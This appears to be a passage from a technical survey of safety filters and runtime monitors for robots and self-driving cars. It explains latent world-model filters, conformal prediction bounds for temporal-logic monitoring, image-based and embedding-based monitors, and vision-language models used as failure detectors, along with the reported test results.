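Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem where they could calculate the right answer. A simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. The filter received the car's heading and an image from above. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, whereas a filter that received the true state made these errors in 1.1% and 0.8% of states. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240 and the true-state filter in 246. The filter lost very little by using images instead of the true state, although the 2,000 training runs covered this tiny environment thoroughly.

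In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a collision rule would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the results were:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
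|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The two risk-estimate filters use the same world model but learn the discounted probability of a failure instead of V. Halving their limit made the robot stop working almost entirely. The latent filter let every run finish, but one in five runs still ended with a fallen block.

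The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 contained random movements and 150 showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which the bag was lifted from its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to four runs, and only one sweet fell out in three of them. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs both with the filter and without it.

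The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder encoded these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, and that the world model predicted the motion of a softer bag. They say their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

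### A model that imagines safety

A filter can only prevent failures that its world model predicts. Gaps in the training data sometimes make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could have prevented it.

Gaps in the training data can also make a dangerous action look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. The model had no data from inside the rectangle, so it produced a scene like those in its training data. Any value function trained on such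 predictions will learn that driving into the rectangle is safe. Checking whether a predicted scene resembles the training data does not help much, because the false scene resembles it too.

Seo and colleagues therefore examine the step from one latent state to the next. They train several networks to predict this step and measure how much the predictions disagree. To separate disagreement from ordinary randomness, they subtract the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. Suppose a skid is equally likely to leave the car at a gap of 4 or 6 m. If every network predicts these two outcomes with equal probability, the networks agree and the measure is zero. If half of them predict 4 m with certainty and the other half 6 m, the combined prediction is the same, but their disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge. The measure is then ln 2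 ≈ 0.69 with the version of entropy that Seo and colleagues use.

If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the step as a failure:

new ℓ = min(ℓ(z), κ·(threshold − u)), where κ is a positive scaling constant.

The value function then learns to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out recordings, so that few ordinary runs trigger many alarms. This limits false alarms but cannot guarantee that an unfamiliar danger will cause disagreement, because the recordings contain no examples of one.

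Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

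The last row shows why it matters to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Counting both randomness and ignorance prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The better filter still overrode more than a third of the robot's actions, five times as many as the original filter did.

### When every prediction agrees and is wrong

Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drives 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone, but the world model had learned from 1,500 runs without such a zone. The networks' disagreement stayed low there because the positions and headings were familiar and only the motion had changed. The filter therefore relied on the world model's predictions, and the car hit an obstacle.

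Their remedy, from September 2026, checks the world model's prediction against the next camera image. The model predicts a latent state, and the encoder then computes one from the actual image. The distance between the two is the observed prediction error. The filter considers all latent states within some radius of the model's next prediction and acts on the lowest value of V among them. In the slippery zone, the error rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

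Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. It aims for the error to exceed the radius in a chosen fraction α of steps, and changes a working level α_t after each one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius covers a share 1 − α_{t+1} of the errors recorded so far. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, one miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.055, so the radius has to cover 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.005, so nine of them undo the effect. A fixed maximum, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing real.

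Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose for short runs. With the settings above, the bound after 100 steps is 10% plus 19% for the adjustment period, plus a tolerance for the calibrated maximum. After 1,000 steps, the 19% falls to 1.9%. The bound covers prediction errors, not collisions, and a few errors larger than the radius just before an obstacle may be enough to cause a crash.

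The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. If the calibration runs contained no slippery zone, the theorem does not cover the case that motivates the method. The correction also comes only after the model has made an observable error. Because both latent states come from the same learned model, a hazard that the encoder leaves out may cause no error. Cao and Bansal nevertheless report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, in simulation and on hardware.

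### Rules with memory

Nearly all these systems enforce "never enter a failure state", or G ¬*failure*. Goodall and Belardinelli's condition Ψ can combine several propositions, but they must all refer to the same moment. The method of He et al. allows a larger class of temporal formulas, yet the rule in both of their environments is "do not enter an unsafe state until the episode ends".

The low-speed zone also requires memory, because the filter has to track whether the car has passed a start sign. A recurrent memory might retain the sign, but only if doing so lowers the training loss. The world model for the Skittles robot could not retain it, because its input covers only the last three time steps, or about a fifth of a second at 15 steps per second.

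The product construction solves this in principle. The filter would track the automaton's state q alongside the latent state and learn

V(z, q) = min(ℓ(q), max over a of V(z′, q′)), with q′ = Δ(q, L(z′)).

Here ℓ(q) is −1 in *violated* and 1 otherwise, Δ is the automaton's transition table, and L is a learned labelling function that reads *sign*, *slow* and *end* from the latent state. V could then be negative for a car that is still outside the zone but approaching too fast to slow down before the sign.

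For this to work, the model's imagined futures must include the signs. A distant sign covers only a few pixels, so a decoder can reconstruct almost the whole image correctly without it. The model would also have to predict signs that are still hidden behind a bend. If it missed a sign, both the filter's record of the past and its prediction of the future would be wrong.

A rule may also change while the robot is in use. Nakamura and colleagues point out that each new constraint requires a new value function, and suggest training a single value function that takes the constraint as an input. Sampling shields are more flexible. If the world model already has a classifier for each proposition, the shield can run a new automaton over the imagined futures without further training, though the backup policy would have to learn the new rule.

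## What can a monitor certify from images at run time?

While a run is in progress, a monitor has only the beginning of the trace, so many rules are still undecided. If the rule is "the gap stays at least 2 m for the first five seconds", the monitor can report a violation as soon as the gap falls below 2 m, but it can confirm the rule only after five seconds.

A predictive monitor tries to reach a verdict sooner by forecasting the rest of the trace. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the example of a random system that satisfies its rule in half of all runs. Before a run starts, the probability that it will satisfy the rule is 50%, but the first 100 steps may already indicate whether it will.

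A monitor needs no forecast if its rules concern only the past, such as "the gap has been at least 2 m for the last three seconds". If it measures the gap exactly, the verdict is certain. If it has only camera images, it must estimate the past gaps, and the estimates can be wrong. Conformal prediction can bound both estimation errors and forecast errors.

### From 99 old errors to a bound on the next one

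Suppose a program predicts the robustness value of "the gap is at least 2 m for the next three seconds", which is the smallest margin over 2 m in that period. The developer sets aside 99 recorded runs, called calibration runs, and computes for each one

R = predicted robustness − actual robustness.

A positive R means the prediction was too optimistic. For a 5% error level, the developer sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, since ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95. Suppose this error is 0.8 m. In a new run, the actual robustness is then at least the predicted value minus 0.8 m, with a probability of at least 95%.

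If the program predicts a robustness of 1.1 m, the lower bound is 0.3 m and the monitor certifies the rule. If it predicts 0.5 m, the lower bound is −0.3 m and the monitor cannot certify the rule, although the car may well satisfy it.

If the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but its larger errors make the monitor certify less often. A 5% error level requires at least 19 other runs, and a 0.1% level requires at least 999.

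The 95% is an average over all runs, so the 5% with excessive errors could all take place at night. The share of certificates that are correct can also be lower than 95%. If the monitor certifies only 20 runs in 100, and those 20 include all five runs with excessive errors, a quarter of its certificates could be false.

### Predicting the robustness or the states

Lindemann and colleagues call the method above direct because it bounds the error in the robustness value. Their indirect method first bounds the error in each predicted state, then computes the worst robustness that those bounds allow. The indirect method can reveal which part of a rule is at risk, but it must divide the permitted error among all predicted steps.

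They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The indirect method divides the 5% error level among the 200 steps, which leaves 0.025% for each and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had 5,680, so the ranking formula set the bound for each step to the largest error recorded at that step. This made the indirect method more cautious than the direct one. With the direct method, the error stayed within its bound in 96 of 100 test flights. Every flight that either method certified obeyed the rule.

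The direct method also monitored two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 calibration runs each. In one of the 200 test drives, the monitor certified the drive, but the car then broke the rule that it must stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre after the first ten seconds.

In these tests, the monitor received measured states, not images, and gave its verdict at one time chosen in advance. A monitor that repeats the calculation at every step has a 5% chance of error each time, and the theorem does not bound the chance of at least one error during the run.

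### When the new run is different

The ranking argument requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs was equally likely. Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable, so developers have to calibrate on whole runs, or on one randomly chosen moment from each.

A retrained policy can break the assumption even if the road and the camera stay the same. Suppose the new policy drives faster and every prediction error doubles. The old bound of 0.8 m then covers only runs whose error used to be at most 0.4 m. If 70 of the 99 calibration errors were that small, the real coverage is about 70%, while the nominal coverage is still 95%. Fog or a new camera can have the same effect. The monitor itself can too, if its alarms make the car brake and the calibration runs included no such braking.

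Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow for a limited change. They assume that the new distribution of runs differs from the old one by at most ε. One of their measures is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The monitor then takes a larger error from the sorted list. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% error level, their formula gives:

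| Assumed shift ε | Error that becomes the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest |
| 0.02 | 97th smallest |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest, the largest recorded |
| 0.05 or more | no finite bound |

More data would not change the last row. A shift of 0.05 allows 5% of the new runs to be unlike anything in the calibration data, with errors of any size, and those runs alone account for the whole permitted error rate.

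In a simple test, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the altitude of a simulated F-16, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet at test time. They estimated the shift between the two at 0.142, so to reach their target of 80% coverage, the bound had to cover about 94% of the calibration errors. The adjusted direct method reached 80%, but the ordinary one did not.

ε is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing errors from both distributions. This requires runs from the new setting, and a developer with enough of those could calibrate on them directly. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the designer choose ε as a safety margin, since its exact value is usually unknown. The guarantee then holds only if the chosen margin is large enough.

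### A monitor that receives only images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön et al., 2026) presents a monitor for past-time STL, the part of signal temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. The same monitor is meant to work for many rules, because operators may change them after deployment.

The designer chooses a list of simple statements called atoms. Each atom applies "always" or "at some point" to one quantity over a recent period, as in "the front margin has been positive for the last 16 steps". The experiments used seven quantities and five periods, which gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 atoms. The monitor can check any rule that combines atoms with "and" and "or". A neural network estimates the robustness of all 70 atoms from the images, and Hoxha and colleagues call this list of 70 numbers the semantic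 basis.

One calibration covers every such rule because "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values and "or" takes the larger. Suppose two atoms have true values of 1.0 and 0.4, the network estimates 1.3 and 0.6, and the calibrated bound on each error is 0.4. Subtracting the bound gives 0.9 and 0.2, both below the true values. The "and" rule then gets 0.2, below its true value of 0.4, and the "or" rule gets 0.9, below its true value of 1.0. The same holds for combinations of any size. If all 70 lowered estimates are below the true values, so is the result for every rule, and the developer does not have to divide the permitted error among the rules.

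Hoxha and colleagues also prove that no smaller set of numbers would suffice if the program may combine them only with operations that, like minimum and maximum, never reverse or magnify a change. Each atom is itself one of the rules, so any sufficient set must determine all 70 values.

The low-speed zone is outside this family. Its past-time version is "if the car has passed a start sign and has not passed an end sign since, it is driving slowly". The car may have passed the start sign minutes ago, but the longest period in the experiments was 16 steps.

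#### Estimating each moment or the whole period

The alternative, a rolling monitor, estimates only the current values of the seven quantities at each step and stores them. To check the last 16 steps, it combines 17 stored estimates, including the current one. This approach is easier to learn and supports more rules, including ones with nested time operators. But its bound has to cover the worst error at any of those 17 steps, even if that error does not affect the result.

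Suppose the true gaps to an obstacle over four steps are 9, 6, 3.5 and 2.4 m, and the estimates are 12, 6.1, 3.6 and 2.5 m. The estimate of the smallest gap is off by only 0.1 m. The largest error is 3 m, when the obstacle is far away, and the rolling monitor's calibration counts this error in full. A semantic-basis monitor estimates the smallest gap directly, so its calibration counts only the error in that estimate.

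In the first test, a simulated robot crossed a junction with three pedestrians, and the monitor received overhead images of 64 × 64 pixels, some with fog or noise. The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives the results for the rule "the front margin has been positive for the last K steps", with a 10% error level. The rule held 100% of the time, to the nearest percent, so an ideal monitor would certify 100%.

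| Test | Guarantee for | K | Error bound, semantic | Error bound, rolling | Certified, semantic | Certified, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | one random moment | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Junction | one random moment | 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Junction | one random moment | 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Junction | whole run | 16 | 5.61 | 6.67 | 36.5% | 36.2% |
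| Waymo | one random moment | 16 | 1.91 | 2.94 | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Waymo | whole run | 16 | 8.78 | 4.27 | 40.7% | 65.5% |

At the junction, the semantic-basis monitor gave a bound four times tighter than the rolling monitor's over 16 steps, but the rolling monitor was slightly better over one step. The network behind both monitors receives only the last four images, so over 16 steps the semantic-basis monitor has to infer 13 earlier steps from those images.

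The bounds in the table are also tighter than bounds covering the whole family of rules would be, because Hoxha and colleagues computed each bound from the errors of the atoms in its own rule. A bound for a new rule can be calculated from the stored errors without new data, but the resulting guarantee covers only that rule.

#### What the Waymo result leaves open

Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitors on overhead views drawn from real Waymo traffic recordings, not on camera footage, so the test included no glare, dirty lenses or vehicles hidden behind others. Both monitors met the promised 90% coverage on these images.

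That guarantee allows many missed violations. One rule in the "safety-critical" group held at 96% of moments. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85% of all moments, and 98.5% of its certificates were correct, but it also certified 31.9% of the moments at which the car was violating the rule. This is consistent with the guarantee because violations were so rare that the missed ones made up little more than 1% of all moments. The rolling monitor certified 10.4% of the violations. Coverage does not show the share of missed violations, so a developer has to measure it separately.

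With the whole-run guarantee, neither monitor certified a violation as safe, but both certified far less. If the robot at the junction stopped whenever its monitor could not certify the 16-step rule, it would stop at more than 60% of moments, even though it never broke the rule.

### Rules written with reference images

The monitors described so far need a measured quantity for every proposition, at least in the calibration runs. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), described in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), instead defines a proposition by example. An encoder maps similar scenes to nearby vectors, called embeddings. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of, say, an empty gripper. The proposition is true if the current image's embedding is within a set distance of the nearest reference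 embedding. The usual operators then combine such propositions over time.

In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "the gripper is always empty" holds for the first three steps and fails at the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object.

Everything depends on the threshold, and Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways. Both use runs in which the truth of the proposition is known at every step:

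- The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of detections that are correct, recall R is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).
- The second uses conformal prediction. For each calibration run, the program finds the largest distance at any step where the proposition was true. It sorts these distances and picks one by the same ranking formula as before. With a 10% error level, the monitor then detects the proposition at every step where it is true, in at least 90% of new runs.

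Kapoor and colleagues compared the two thresholds on a simulated car. For the proposition "the car has reached the goal", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the region the car had to avoid, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92.

High recall helps safety only for some propositions. If the proposition is "the car is in the forbidden region", a missed detection means a missed alarm. But if the rule requires the proposition "the car is slow" to hold, a looser threshold accepts more fast driving as slow and hides violations. A designer would then need a guarantee against false detections, which this calibration does not give.

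#### Tests on real robots

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL on real images from DROID, a large collection of recordings of robot arms. On five tasks with two to four phases each, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and identified the order of the phases correctly in four tasks. They compared it with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that was given each phase's description and images and had to judge whether the robot had completed the phase. Qwen2-VL-2B had a mean F1 score of 0.390 and identified the order correctly in two tasks.

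This comparison favours ETL, because Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, while ETL's encoder came from a video model trained on DROID itself. Qwen2-VL-2B still scored slightly higher on the four-phase task, with an F1 of 0.585 against ETL's 0.531.

In a further test on 15 recordings, ETL had to detect that the gripper had released an object. An open gripper looks much the same before it grasps something as after it lets go. Recall was 1.0, but precision was 0.162 and the monitor was correct at only 16.3% of steps. These figures imply that it reported a release at nearly every step. Kapoor and colleagues note that it still identified the order "hold, then release" in every recording. But a monitor that reports a release at almost every step will report one at some point after any grasp, so this result is weak evidence that ETL can detect a release.

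### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model needs no reference images or thresholds, because an engineer can describe the failure in words. Published tests of models larger than Qwen2-VL-2B have had mixed results.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as monitors of a robot's progress. All three raised many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given video. GPT-4o was the most reliable. The other two often confused closed lids with open ones in a box-closing task. A combined system called Sentinel adds a second detector that checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent. Sentinel caught every failure and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

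*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check at every step whether the robot is in a failure state. A single "yes" marks the whole run as a failure. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false "yes", 63% of successful 100-step runs would be marked as failures. *ReAP* (2026) describes two models trained specifically to detect failures, Guardian on artificial failures and ViFailback on real ones.

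To check temporal rules for driving, a model must track the order of events. In *From Segments to Scenes* (2025), GPT-5-mini did well at putting video segments in order, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was better at finding when an action took place. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% of questions correctly. People scored only 62.5%, so some of the errors may be due to the questions. The result in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) is more worrying for a monitor, because six open-source models gave confident driving decisions even without an image.

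These models are older or smaller than the strongest ones of autumn 2026, so their scores probably understate what a current model could do. A better model would still have no guarantee. A developer could calibrate its confidence on recorded runs, as with any other predictor, but the result would depend on the same exchangeability assumption.

### What each guarantee covers

A guarantee of 90% or 95% can mean quite different things, depending on what has to be right and for how long:

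| Method | What has to be right | At which moments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, Lindemann and colleagues | the forecast for one formula | one moment, fixed in advance |
| Robust version, Zhao and colleagues | the same, if the shift is at most ε | one moment, fixed in advance |
| Image monitor, Hoxha and colleagues, weaker form | all formulas in the family, or one with a tighter bound | one random moment in the run |
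| Image monitor, stronger form | the same | every moment in the run |
| ETL, Kapoor and colleagues | detection of one proposition whenever it is true | every moment in the run |

The weaker form of the image monitor allows its bound to fail at 10% of time steps on average. A Waymo recording has 88 steps, about 72 of which have enough history for the longest rule, so the bound could fail at around seven steps in each recording. For the rule "never collide", a single failure may be enough for the monitor to miss a violation.

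ETL's guarantee covers whole runs but only one proposition. If a rule uses five propositions, each with a 10% error level, the method guarantees only that at least 50% of runs will have no missed detections for any of the five. Even in those runs, the formula's verdict may be wrong, because false detections can also change it.

### What can a system do after an alarm?

An alarm is useful only if the system can still act on it. Suppose a car holds a speed of 10 m/s and needs 15 m to stop under full braking. If the alarm comes at a gap of 20 m, the car can stop 5 m before the obstacle. An alarm at a gap of 10 m is also correct, but it comes too late. A monitor that checks only the past can still warn in time if the rule's threshold leaves room for braking. If it checks the gap once a second, the car can travel another 10 m before the next check, so the threshold must be at least 25 m, or 27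 m if the estimated gap may be 2 m too high.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot could still be rescued. They saved the complete state of simulated manipulation runs at regular intervals, then restarted each failed run from its saved states and tried different responses. In one set of tests, the policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs. In 14 of them, continuing from at least one saved state had an estimated 50% or higher chance of success. This count rose to 34 when they also tried a fixed recovery movement, in which the robot stops, lets go if necessary and pulls back. In the other 32, neither response reached 50% from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have made either likely to work. In other tests, the recovery movement made outcomes worse.

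The remaining option is to stop and start again, so each false alarm wastes about one reset plus the repeated work. Suppose 10 runs in 100 fail, and stopping a failing run immediately saves a quarter of the time a reset takes. Catching all 10 failures immediately then saves the time of 2.5 resets, which two or three false alarms among the 90 successful runs would cancel. Using measured timings, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put the limit on the false-alarm rate at 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a detector that recognises every failure immediately. One real monitor, set for 5% false alarms, wasted more time than it saved. Sentinel's 13% would be well above the limit, though its tasks and timings were different.

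These failures were harmless because each robot just ran out of time. If every detected failure also prevented damage equivalent to ten resets, the ten detections in the example would offset about 100 false alarms, more than the 90 successful runs could produce. Detection could have this larger benefit when a car can avoid a collision by braking, though braking may itself be unsafe if another car is close behind.
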